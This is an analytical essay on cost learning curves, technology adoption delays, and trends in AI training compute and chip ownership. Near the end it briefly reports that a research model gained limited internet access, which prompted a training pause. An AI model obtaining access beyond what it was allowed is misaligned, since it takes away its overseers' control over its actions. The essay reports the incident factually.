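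For example, the robot's camera had to pick out metal patterns on each board. The designers had tested it on sample boards from the factory, which happened to be green, and it sometimes failed on light yellow ones. The workers knew that board colours varied but not that this mattered. In another case, the designers had used adhesive tape instead of solder paste in the laboratory, because the paste would have brought costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, chips slid sideways off the small mounds of paste.

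In 15 of the 22 cases, the information needed to prevent the problem already existed in the factory while the designers were working. In 10 of those 15, the designers also had the information but did not see its relevance until the machine failed. The other seven problems arose from later changes. For instance, engineers made the plastic coating on the boards slightly thinner, and the laser began to reflect off metal layers inside the board.

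Production caused improvement here, but the variety of conditions mattered more than the number of units. For example, processing a thousand green boards would not reveal a problem that occurs only with yellow ones. Most of the mismatches that existed from the start were found within a month of installation, while improvements based on the users' own experience came later. Such progress should therefore come in bursts after each change to the process. Von Hippel and Tyre note that this agrees with Mishina's study of the B-17 bomber, where savings followed changes in the production process more closely than the number of planes.

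The study did not measure costs, and designers might have found the faults without production. They can simulate a factory more completely or hire engineers who have seen similar failures, as builders of nuclear power plants do at great expense. These methods help less when workers later change how they use a machine, because designers can hardly foresee such changes.

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a major carmaker's assembly plant to examine where knowledge gained through production ends up. Workers were an important channel for learning, but most of the knowledge did not stay with them. Levitt and his co-authors consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. What one shift learned also passed to another. This helps explain why costs rarely jump back up, because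 a plant whose knowledge existed only in workers' heads would lose some of it whenever people left.

Even with such rich data, the effects of experience and time were hard to separate. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) point out in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that the two estimated effects on defects had opposite signs in the plant's weekly data, but not in the larger set of daily data.

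### Research that follows the market

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, found a different explanation for falling costs at one large chemical company. They estimated learning curves for 221 of its speciality chemicals, then used its cost and research records and the knowledge of its staff to explain why the curves differed. Cost and experience were most strongly linked for products that the company had singled out for specific projects, particularly research on the production process. Production experience generally did not prompt or guide this research.

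Cumulative output still predicted lower costs, because it was related to how much the company expected to sell, and expected sales determined which research was worth doing. Suppose a research project costs $100,000 and saves one cent per kilogram. It pays for itself in six months if the company sells 20 million kilograms a year, but takes a century if it sells 100,000. A company therefore does more research on products with large past sales, and those products get cheaper faster, even if nobody learns anything from making them.

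This weakens the case for learning by doing more than the case for a causal link between demand and cost. A government that credibly promises to buy a product for many years gives firms a reason to do the research. A single large order that nobody expects to recur should give them much less reason, although it adds just as much to cumulative production.

Other investments can also look like learning. Jovanovic (1995) notes that when firms introduce a product, they train workers, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running, and that this costly early effort has lasting effects on productivity. Yet the many real-world examples and experiments give Jovanovic a strong impression that learning by doing matters a lot. The gains range from a few per cent in some individual tasks to a tenfold increase in airframe assembly.

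### Why simple learning rates tend to be too high

In *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus bases his argument that learning rates are generally overestimated on two equations, one for cost and one for demand:

cost = constant × z^(−b) × e^(−at)

demand = constant × c^(−ε) × e^(dt)

Here z is experience and b the true learning exponent. Causes unrelated to experience lower the logarithm of cost by a each year. Demand would grow at the rate d if prices stayed the same, and it also rises by about ε per cent for each 1% fall in price. If price equals cost and everything grows exponentially, an analyst who plots cost against experience finds the exponent

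apparent b = (a + bd)/(d + aε)

The error is a(1 − bε)/(d + aε). The following table shows how large it can be if d is 6% a year and ε is 1.

| Yearly fall in cost from other causes (a) | Apparent learning rate if the true rate is 0% | Apparent learning rate if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 9% | 17% |
| 2% | 16% | 22% |
| 4% | 24% | 29% |

In the last row, a product whose makers learn nothing from production seems to have a learning rate of 24%, and its costs follow Wright's law exactly. Nordhaus warns that such errors lead energy models to favour the wrong technologies.

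The bias can also be downward. If other causes raise costs, as pollution controls did for American coal plants, a is negative and a simple learning curve understates how much builders learned.

Adding a time trend to the analysis is a poor remedy when experience grows steadily. Lafond and colleagues point out that the estimated exponents in Nordhaus's own data can change more than tenfold when he adds a trend. His argument thus shows that most published learning rates are unreliable, but not that the true rates are small. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Söderholm and Sundqvist on renewable energy. When that analysis included research spending, the time trend tended to absorb the effect of research and leave the estimate for experience fairly stable.

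### Liberty ships, bombers and armoured cars

Wartime orders offer a way to solve this problem. The most famous case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American yards built by the thousand. In 1965, Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to what workers and yards had learned.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, returned to the records in the US National Archives and compiled new data on the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. Including the investment data changed the estimated rate of learning. According to Lafond and colleagues, earlier work had greatly overestimated learning, and labour productivity had risen mostly because the yards had more capital. Part of the gain also came from building lower-quality ships.

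Defenders of the older view can reply that the orders prompted the investment, so demand did reduce the labour needed for each ship. But when equipment replaces workers, the fall in labour hours overstates the fall in total cost, because the equipment costs money too. Changes in quality can also hide progress. Lafond and colleagues report that in India, unit costs tended to rise with experience in sectors that did a lot of research, perhaps because the research went into better products.

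The shipyards also provide evidence on whether experience fades. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, estimated a much lower rate of forgetting than earlier studies had, possibly zero. If yards had forgotten quickly, costs would have depended mostly on recent output, which fluctuates far more than a running total. Lasting knowledge therefore helps keep a cost curve smooth when production is erratic.

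Evidence from single factories is mixed on whether productivity keeps growing after output falls. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped growing once the company scaled back B-17 production, and he rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 cars a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously.

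### Experience and time in wartime production

To study more than single cases, Lafond and colleagues collected data on hundreds of American military products. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and price had little influence on total orders because the army bought what it needed for the battlefield. In 1940, officials had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 only three remained: fast delivery, keeping the best factories for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed little extra machinery.

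Because output surged and then fell, experience and time were less closely correlated than usual. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.86 in the three sets of records, compared with more than 0.9 in all the corresponding data on the chemical industry. The learning rates below are calculated from the exponents that Lafond and colleagues estimated with and without a time trend.

| Records | Average monthly fall in cost | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the trend |
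|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Leaving out the time trend raises the estimated learning rate in all three cases, as Nordhaus's argument implies, but experience still has an effect when the trend is included. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally to the savings. Once they accounted for both, the current rate of output had almost no further effect, so economies of scale do not seem to explain the savings.

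The exact split is uncertain. The 33% comes from month-to-month changes in labour hours. When Lafond and colleagues analysed the level of hours, the trend was only 0.4% a month, or about 6% of the average fall. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when they gave each branch its own trend, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original value.

They also had to guess how much experience firms had before the war. They set prior experience for each model at a fifth of its wartime output, because American manufacturers had built about 60,000 planes before the war and some 300,000 during it. For the 680 P-61 Black Widow fighters, they calculated as if 136 had already been built. Other plausible guesses often gave the trend a larger role, up to about 70%.

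The causes of the trend are also unclear. The estimate from monthly changes has labour hours falling 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year, much faster than ordinary background progress. The trend may include the effects of new machinery and wartime research, for which Lafond and colleagues had no monthly product data. They expect that omission to inflate both estimates if research lowered costs, but note that much military research aimed at better weapons, not cheaper ones. The measure of experience likewise reflects anything that grew with a product's cumulative output, including research on that product. The study therefore separates causes specific to one product from causes common to all products, rather than learning from research.

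Wartime results may not carry over to peacetime. The government renegotiated contracts after the fact and typically left producers a profit of 5–13%, which gave them less reason to cut costs than peacetime firms have. On the other hand, wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, while solar panels and chips changed greatly as their costs fell.

If the rough half-and-half split does hold elsewhere, steady production growth is only one of the reasons cost curves are straight. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year while its experience grows by 30% a year. If production then levels off, experience will be growing by only 7.5% a year a decade later. Cost would then be falling by 2.5% a year if experience were the only cause of the decline, by about 6% if half the decline came from a time trend, and still by 10% if all of it did. Because most prices fluctuate so much,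 a forecaster would need several years of flat production to tell these cases apart.

### Improvement before anything is for sale

According to Lafond and colleagues, Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee showed in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (2015) that some technologies improve significantly before they reach the market. Experience with commercial production cannot have caused this early progress, because there had been no commercial production yet.

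A defender of Wright's law can reply that laboratories gain experience too. Researchers make many samples and test many methods, and in search models more trials lower costs, whether or not anyone sells the results. Besides, progress before the first sale affects where a cost curve starts, but is weak evidence of how fast the cost will fall afterwards.

Under this reply, Wright's law still describes products already on sale, but production is no longer the only source of progress. Research that improves a technology before its launch may continue after sales begin, and may account for part of the apparent time trend in later cost data. It also makes some of the production possible, since nobody buys a technology that is too expensive or works too badly. Production can therefore contribute to progress only after earlier progress has made the technology good enough to sell.

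## Adoption and replacement delays

A better method lowers an industry's costs only as factories adopt it, and most already own working equipment. The economist Robert Solow observed in 1960 that many innovations, if not most, take effect only through new durable equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic's *Accounting for Growth* (2001) bases its models of economic growth on this point.

### Averaging over vintages

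A vintage is all the equipment that firms install in one period, and it carries that period's technology until they scrap it. If vintage v makes a share s(v,t) of the industry's output in year t, at a unit cost of c(v), the average cost is

C(t) = sum over all vintages of s(v,t) × c(v)

An invention changes the cost of production only on new equipment, so the average cost across all equipment changes only as fast as firms adopt the new equipment. Suppose equipment lasts T years and firms replace an equal part of it every year. Each vintage then makes up 1/T of the total, and the average cost is the mean of the best technology's cost over the past T years. If T is 20 and an invention halves the cost of production on new equipment, the average takes 20 years to halve, falling by 2.5% in the first year and 4.8% in the last.

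The same averaging evens out a series of unequal inventions. For small changes, each year's fall in the log of average cost is the mean of the last T yearly falls in the log cost of the best technology, where T is the equipment's lifetime in years. If those falls are independent, averaging divides their volatility by √T. Equipment that lasts 20 years cuts volatility by a factor of about 4.5, and equipment that lasts four years halves it. Averaging doesn't reduce uncertainty about total progress over periods much longer than T, because every step, large or small, eventually reaches the average.

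Old equipment survives because its owner has already paid for it. A firm will keep a plant that costs $80 per unit to run if a more efficient new one would cost $50 per unit to run plus $40 per unit for the equipment. In the economist W. E. G. Salter's 1960 model, the range of vintages of equipment in use depends on how much better the new ones are and on the prices of labour and equipment. Growth in demand changes the share of output that each vintage produces.

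The resulting differences can be large. Greenwood and Jovanovic report that the best plants in an industry are two, three or more times as productive as the average one. If the cost of the best technology falls steadily at the rate m, the formula gives

average cost / best cost = (e^(mT) − 1)/(mT)

At 5% a year and with equipment that lasts twenty years, this ratio is 1.7. Slow replacement can therefore explain much of the gap, though differences in management presumably contribute too.

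Two things limit how much old equipment can smooth published cost curves. First, many of the curves show prices, and where firms are building new plants, competition pushes prices toward the full cost of producing in a new plant, even while old plants still make most of the output. Second, fast growth keeps equipment young. Experience with solar panels grew by about 37% a year, so it doubled every 2.2 years. If factory capacity grew at the same pace, then at any time at least half of it was no more than 2.2 years old.

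### A halving of cost that spreads over ten years

Adoption usually follows an S-curve, as the progress of a single chip technology does. Take a method that halves a cost of $100, and suppose its share of output rises along a logistic S-curve from 10% to 90% in ten years. If t is the number of years since the share was 10%,

share = 1/(1 + 81^(−(t − 5)/10))

| Year (t) | Share of output | Average cost | Fall over the past year |
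|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $95.00 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 21% | $89.44 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 39% | $80.41 | 5.8% |
| 6 | 61% | $69.59 | 7.2% |
| 8 | 79% | $60.55 | 6.4% |
| 10 | 90% | $55.00 | 4.1% |

The largest one-year fall is 7.2%, in the sixth year. On a logarithmic chart, that is about a ninth of the invention's whole effect. The usual yearly noise in solar panel prices is about twice the size of this fall and would easily hide it.

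The S-curve is only an approximation. Metcalfe notes in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that many real adoption curves rise early and then have a long tail. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them. A different shape would change the year and size of the largest fall, but any gradual rise in the share has a similar smoothing effect.

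As Metcalfe points out, a new method also tends to improve while it spreads, and the method it displaces may improve too. A single plant may need years to get the full benefit of a new method. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a study of 2,000 firms in which learning raised a plant's productivity by 15% over its first fourteen years. Output can also rise on old equipment, as it did at a cotton mill known as Lawrence no. 2, which added no new equipment between 1836 and 1856 but increased its output per hour by 2.3% a year, or 58% in total.

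### How long adoption takes

The middle column below gives adoption times that Greenwood and Jovanovic collected from several studies. The last column applies the example above to these times, as if each innovation had halved an average cost.

| Innovation | Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Largest one-year fall in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel locomotives in the United States | 12 | 6.1% |
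| Average of 21 new products | 15 | 4.9% |
| Average of 265 innovations | 41 | 1.8% |
| Steam locomotives in the United States | 54 | 1.4% |

The economist Edwin Mansfield distinguished between the time firms take to start using an innovation and the time they then take to replace their old technology. He studied 12 innovations in coal, iron and steel, brewing, and railways. According to Metcalfe, it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to start using an important innovation. Of 30 randomly chosen railways, more than 70% took over eight years to replace steam with diesel completely, and 10% took more than 14.

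Such delays also have causes other than durable equipment. *Competitive Diffusion* argues that the age of the old equipment alone cannot explain why diesel locomotives spread so slowly, and proposes that it is costly for firms to learn what others know. Hybrid corn is a clearer case, since farmers plant a new crop every year and had no old equipment to wear out before they could switch. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports that hybrids yielded about 15–20% more than ordinary varieties. Farmers doubted this at first, and almost none used hybrid seed for all their corn the first time they tried it.

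Hybrid corn reached 10% of the corn acreage in parts of Iowa in 1936, but in parts of Alabama only after 1948. Much of this difference came from the supply of seed, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region and started where they expected the largest market. Once seed was available, the speed of adoption still varied. On Griliches's scale, a speed of 1.0 means that the hybrids' share rose from 12% to 88% in four years, and 0.5 means that it took eight. A 20% gain in yield would then raise a region's average yield by at most 4.6% in any one year at a speed of 1.0, and by at most 2.3% at 0.5. The national average rose even more gradually, because the regions started at different times.

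Griliches and Mansfield both found that profitable innovations spread faster. In Mansfield's data, profitability and the cost of the equipment accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in adoption rates. Firms have the strongest reason to hurry when an invention saves a lot, so adoption delays do less to smooth the largest drops in cost.

Delays are longer across countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. These delays smooth the world's average cost because they differ substantially from country to country. If every country switched exactly 45 years after an invention, the average would still jump, just 45 years later. Newer technologies have spread faster than old ones, so this source of smoothness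 may be getting weaker.

### A direct comparison: mainframe computers

Most adoption studies follow one innovation and do not show how much smoother average practice is than best practice. Greenstein (1994), in *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, provides figures for both. He combined a quality-adjusted price index for new mainframes with yearly estimates of how many of each model American users had installed. Best practice is the index for the newest machines. Average practice is the mean of the index values for all installed machines, each taken from the year its model came out. The volatilities and largest falls below are calculated from his yearly figures.

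| 1968–1983 | Best practice | Average practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fall in log cost | 0.164 | 0.144 |
| Volatility | 0.099 | 0.059 |
| Largest one-year fall | 33% (1977–78) | 21% (1982–83) |

The average cost fell almost as fast as the cost of the best technology and was about 40% less volatile. In 1977–78, when the cost of the best technology dropped by a third, the average fell by only 11%. The true smoothing was probably stronger, because the company that counted the machines changed its definition of a mainframe several times, which added false jumps to the average.

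Averaging smooths the cost curve less when a few models dominate. Users bought new mainframes every year, but many bought the same design. Machines from 1965, mostly IBM's System/360, made up more than 40% of all mainframes in use in 1970. The cost level of the median machine therefore stayed the same from 1969 to 1972, fell by 65% in the next two years as users moved to newer IBM models, and then did not change again until 1977.

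Greenstein considers this adoption fast. Average practice was about 5 years behind the best in 1968 and nearly 11 years behind by 1979, but he thinks this average gives too much weight to very old machines that people hardly used. The median machine was never more than 7 years behind.

### When delays end in a surge

Electric motors spread much more slowly. According to Devine (1983), steam engines still supplied around 80% of the power that drove American factory machinery at the turn of the century. Electric motors accounted for about 78% of the capacity in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory. The economic historian Paul David, whose work Greenwood and Jovanovic cite, attributed the delay partly to the durability of old plants that ran on steam and water power. Fast-growing industries, such as tobacco, tended to adopt electricity first.

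Productivity rose unevenly during this long transition. David and Wright report in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* that manufacturing output relative to capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. The timing fits the switch to electricity, although other changes in the 1920s may have contributed.

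Slow adoption removes sudden jumps from a curve, but it can also add long bends. In a simulation by Greenwood and Jovanovic, delays turned faster invention into slower progress for a while. The yearly improvement in new equipment rose from 3.5% to 5%, but firms were assumed to adopt the new technology gradually and have more to learn about it. Labour productivity stalled and took about thirty years to return to its old path. Without the learning, it took ten years less.

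### AI chips: a short delay

Buyers of AI chips switch to new designs much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated how much computing performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. After inflation, this grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives the same figure and shows that the gains came in spurts. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to its Blackwell generation.

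The table uses Epoch AI's figures for spending and performance by chip. A value of 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar, all chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q3 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 |

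Blackwell went from nothing to 79% of spending in five quarters. Adoption this fast spreads the effect of a new generation over only about a year, which is too short to fill the gap before the next one. If a method that halves costs goes from 10% to 90% of output in two years instead of ten, the largest one-year fall in average cost is 29% instead of 7%.

Epoch AI's method exaggerates the steps somewhat because it assigns most chips a single price for their whole time on sale and misses gradual price cuts. It also uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which can differ greatly from what users get in practice.

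New purchases also change faster than the stock of chips in use. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the performance per dollar of newly bought chips rose by 119%. Assuming no chips were retired, the performance per dollar of all chips sold since the start of 2023 rose by 53% over the same period. This larger group still changed quickly because 59% of the spending on it came in the final year.

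### What happens when invention stops

Delays don't smooth records for the best device, and they don't add to long-run progress. If invention is steady and replacement time is constant, average cost falls at the same percentage rate as the cost of the best technology, but some years behind it. The trend therefore continues only if there are new inventions.

However, a long delay can hide for years the fact that inventions have stopped. Take again an industry with twenty-year equipment in which the cost of the best technology has been falling by 5% a year. If that technology stopped improving today, the industry could still lower its average cost by 42% by replacing old equipment. Ten years later, the average would still be falling by 2.8% a year, a slowdown that an analyst with noisy data might attribute to chance. After twenty years, the average would stop falling.

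## AI training compute: many actors or a few firms

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train an AI model, has also risen along a fairly straight line on a logarithmic chart. Unlike the price of a solar panel, which falls only if somebody finds a cheaper way to make one, training compute is an input that a company can increase just by buying more chips. The line could be straight because many independent spending decisions average out, or because a few firms keep making the same decision.

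### How Epoch AI measures the trend

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×), according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's dashboard. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train each model, keeps the models that were among the five largest when they came out, and fits an exponential trend to them.

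An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which covered the ten largest models up to May 2024, compared the trend in training compute with estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from there implies 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4–8 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. The estimates for those models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall within these ranges. This is an easier test than forecasting, because the growth rate came partly from the same models. Data from before June 2020 gave rates between about 3× and 7× a year, which would have put GPT-4 between 0.8 and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

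A single firm can change the estimated growth rate of AI training compute. Google DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used so much compute that including them lowers the estimate for the largest models after 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year.

The way Epoch AI selects models also hides some unevenness. If a company trains a smaller model than its last one, the new model may miss the top five, and the decrease won't appear in the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes such a case. Every earlier GPT model had probably used more compute than its predecessor, but GPT-5 probably used less. The models with the most compute were often not the best ones. Most of the best-performing models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while growth of 5× a year would have meant 56 times as much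 by the end of that period.

The most recent part of the line is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extending the line from GPT-3 to November 2026 gives about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP if compute grows 4× a year and nearly 10²⁸ if it grows 5×, or 5 to 19 times the figure for Grok 4. Developers may have trained models that large without publishing the figures, or growth may have slowed.

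### How much of the growth is spending

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5× a year. Together with the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, this implies that training compute grows 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2× a year, close to the measured rate. On a log scale, increased spending accounts for ln 3.5/ln 5.2, or 76%, of this growth.

This split is rough because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023, and because training costs include staff, servers and networking as well as chips. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that costs grew more slowly over a longer period, by 2.4× a year since 2016. With the 1.35× a year that Epoch AI has used elsewhere for hardware, spending's share is still 74%, but the two rates multiply to only 3.2× a year, which is less than compute actually grew.

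Some of the money paid for longer training runs instead of more chips. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. This cannot go on for long, because a lab that starts a run earlier must commit to older chips and methods. Suppose a lab wants a model ready by a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve at the rate g per year. A run of T years is then worth an amount proportional to

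T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips per run.

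Spending has grown much more slowly in the industry as a whole. The five largest American cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. With chips improving at 1.49× a year, that would buy 2.5× as much compute each year, which matches the growth Epoch AI reports since 2024 in the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter. Frontier training compute has grown twice as fast because the leading developers' budgets have grown faster than everyone else's. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending has grown 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic, whose spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

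### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is measured here as the number of chips weighted by their speed, with one Nvidia H100 as the unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million units, a quarter of the total. The shares below are rounded from Epoch AI's estimates.

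| Owner | Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 0.063 |
| Microsoft | 17% | 0.029 |
| Amazon | 13% | 0.017 |
| Meta | 11% | 0.012 |
| Oracle | 5% | 0.003 |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 0.002 |
| xAI | 3% | 0.001 |
| All others, including Chinese companies | 22% | Close to 0 if split among many |

The squared shares add up to about 0.125, so the effective number of owners is about eight. We do not know exactly how the last row divides up, but this has little effect on the result because the largest owners determine most of it. If a single company owned everything in that row, the effective number would still be about six.

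The companies that own AI chips often do not decide what to train on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use much of their own for advertising, recommendations or, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute the five developers with the most use for research, training and serving their products.

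| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The effective number of developers among these five is 4.5. If their compute fluctuated independently and by the same typical percentage, the total would fluctuate 47% as much as a single developer's. If their fluctuations had a correlation of 0.5, the total would fluctuate 78% as much. Averaging over so few firms can't smooth out erratic growth, so each firm's own growth must be fairly steady.

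Up to May 2024, the compute used to train the largest models grew about 5× a year at OpenAI, 5× at Google DeepMind and 7× at Meta, according to Epoch AI. The uncertainty ranges are wide (3× to 10× for OpenAI), but such similar rates suggest that the firms were responding to the same opportunities and to one another. The data centres OpenAI uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to the company. Capacity therefore roughly tripled each year, and with better chips as well, OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years by Epoch AI's estimate.

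### What the rest of the market contributes

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the five developers' share was 38%. If installing new chips takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million were operating and the share was about half.

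Likely candidates for the rest, according to You, include smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely downloadable models, and users of AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Other buyers include dozens of smaller cloud companies. Projects that other countries' governments promote as "sovereign AI" brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

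This wider market helps frontier developers grow steadily by acting as a reserve, rather than by averaging out their decisions. As long as they use a minority of the world's chips, they can expand faster than chip production by renting capacity that would otherwise go to someone else. They can also rent from each other, so a developer that has bought too many chips can supply a rival that has too few, and the chips stay in use. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic.

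Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. A long interruption at either company would affect nearly every developer at once, whatever the effective number of owners or users.

### Shared shocks and single-firm shocks

These companies are not fully independent, because they react to the same unexpected events. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, almost all the others changed their plans, and companies throughout the industry rushed to buy chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since.

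Yet the largest training runs of that period, including those for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, stayed near their earlier trend. Total chip purchases were thus less steady than the compute used to train a few top models. If averaging over many buyers kept frontier compute smooth, we would expect total purchases to be steadier. The comparison is imperfect because it sets chip sales against the training compute of finished models, and only a few models define the trend.

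Debt creates another link. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of the five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would need outside money to keep expanding. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that such firms' AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that their total potential exposure is slightly more than $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees.

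The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. Investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly since July. If lenders lost confidence, several chip owners and the developers who rent from them would have to cut back at the same time. That has not happened so far. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic on Epoch AI's site concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

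A US export rule in force since 19 November 2026 could slow many Chinese AI developers at once but barely change a trend based on the five largest models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also extends licence requirements to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for many American-owned users. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but that share excludes smuggled chips and whatever they rent abroad, so they may lose a larger part of their supply than it implies. American developers lose nothing directly and may find more capacity to rent.

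OpenAI's pauses were a shock to a single firm. In August 2026 it stopped reinforcement-learning training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and paused its largest frontier run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

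Pauses of this length are barely visible on a chart. With training compute growing 5× a year, a two-week delay leaves a developer 6% below its planned level, while the trend since 2020 spans a factor of 10,000. A one-year pause would leave the developer at a fifth of its planned level, but the trend would show a gap only if no rival trained a model of the planned size.

### Rivalry and construction times

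Competition makes it less likely that everyone will stop voluntarily. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites built for xAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held it. When one company falls behind, another can still extend the record. Similar competition helped keep chipmakers on the timetable of Moore's law.

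Rivalry gives firms a reason to train better models, not necessarily larger ones. In the case of GPT-5, competition reduced the compute used to train a leading model. OpenAI had found that extra training on reasoning tasks, after the main run, improved a model more cheaply than a bigger main run did. Epoch AI argues that applying the new method at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, You suggests that OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster.

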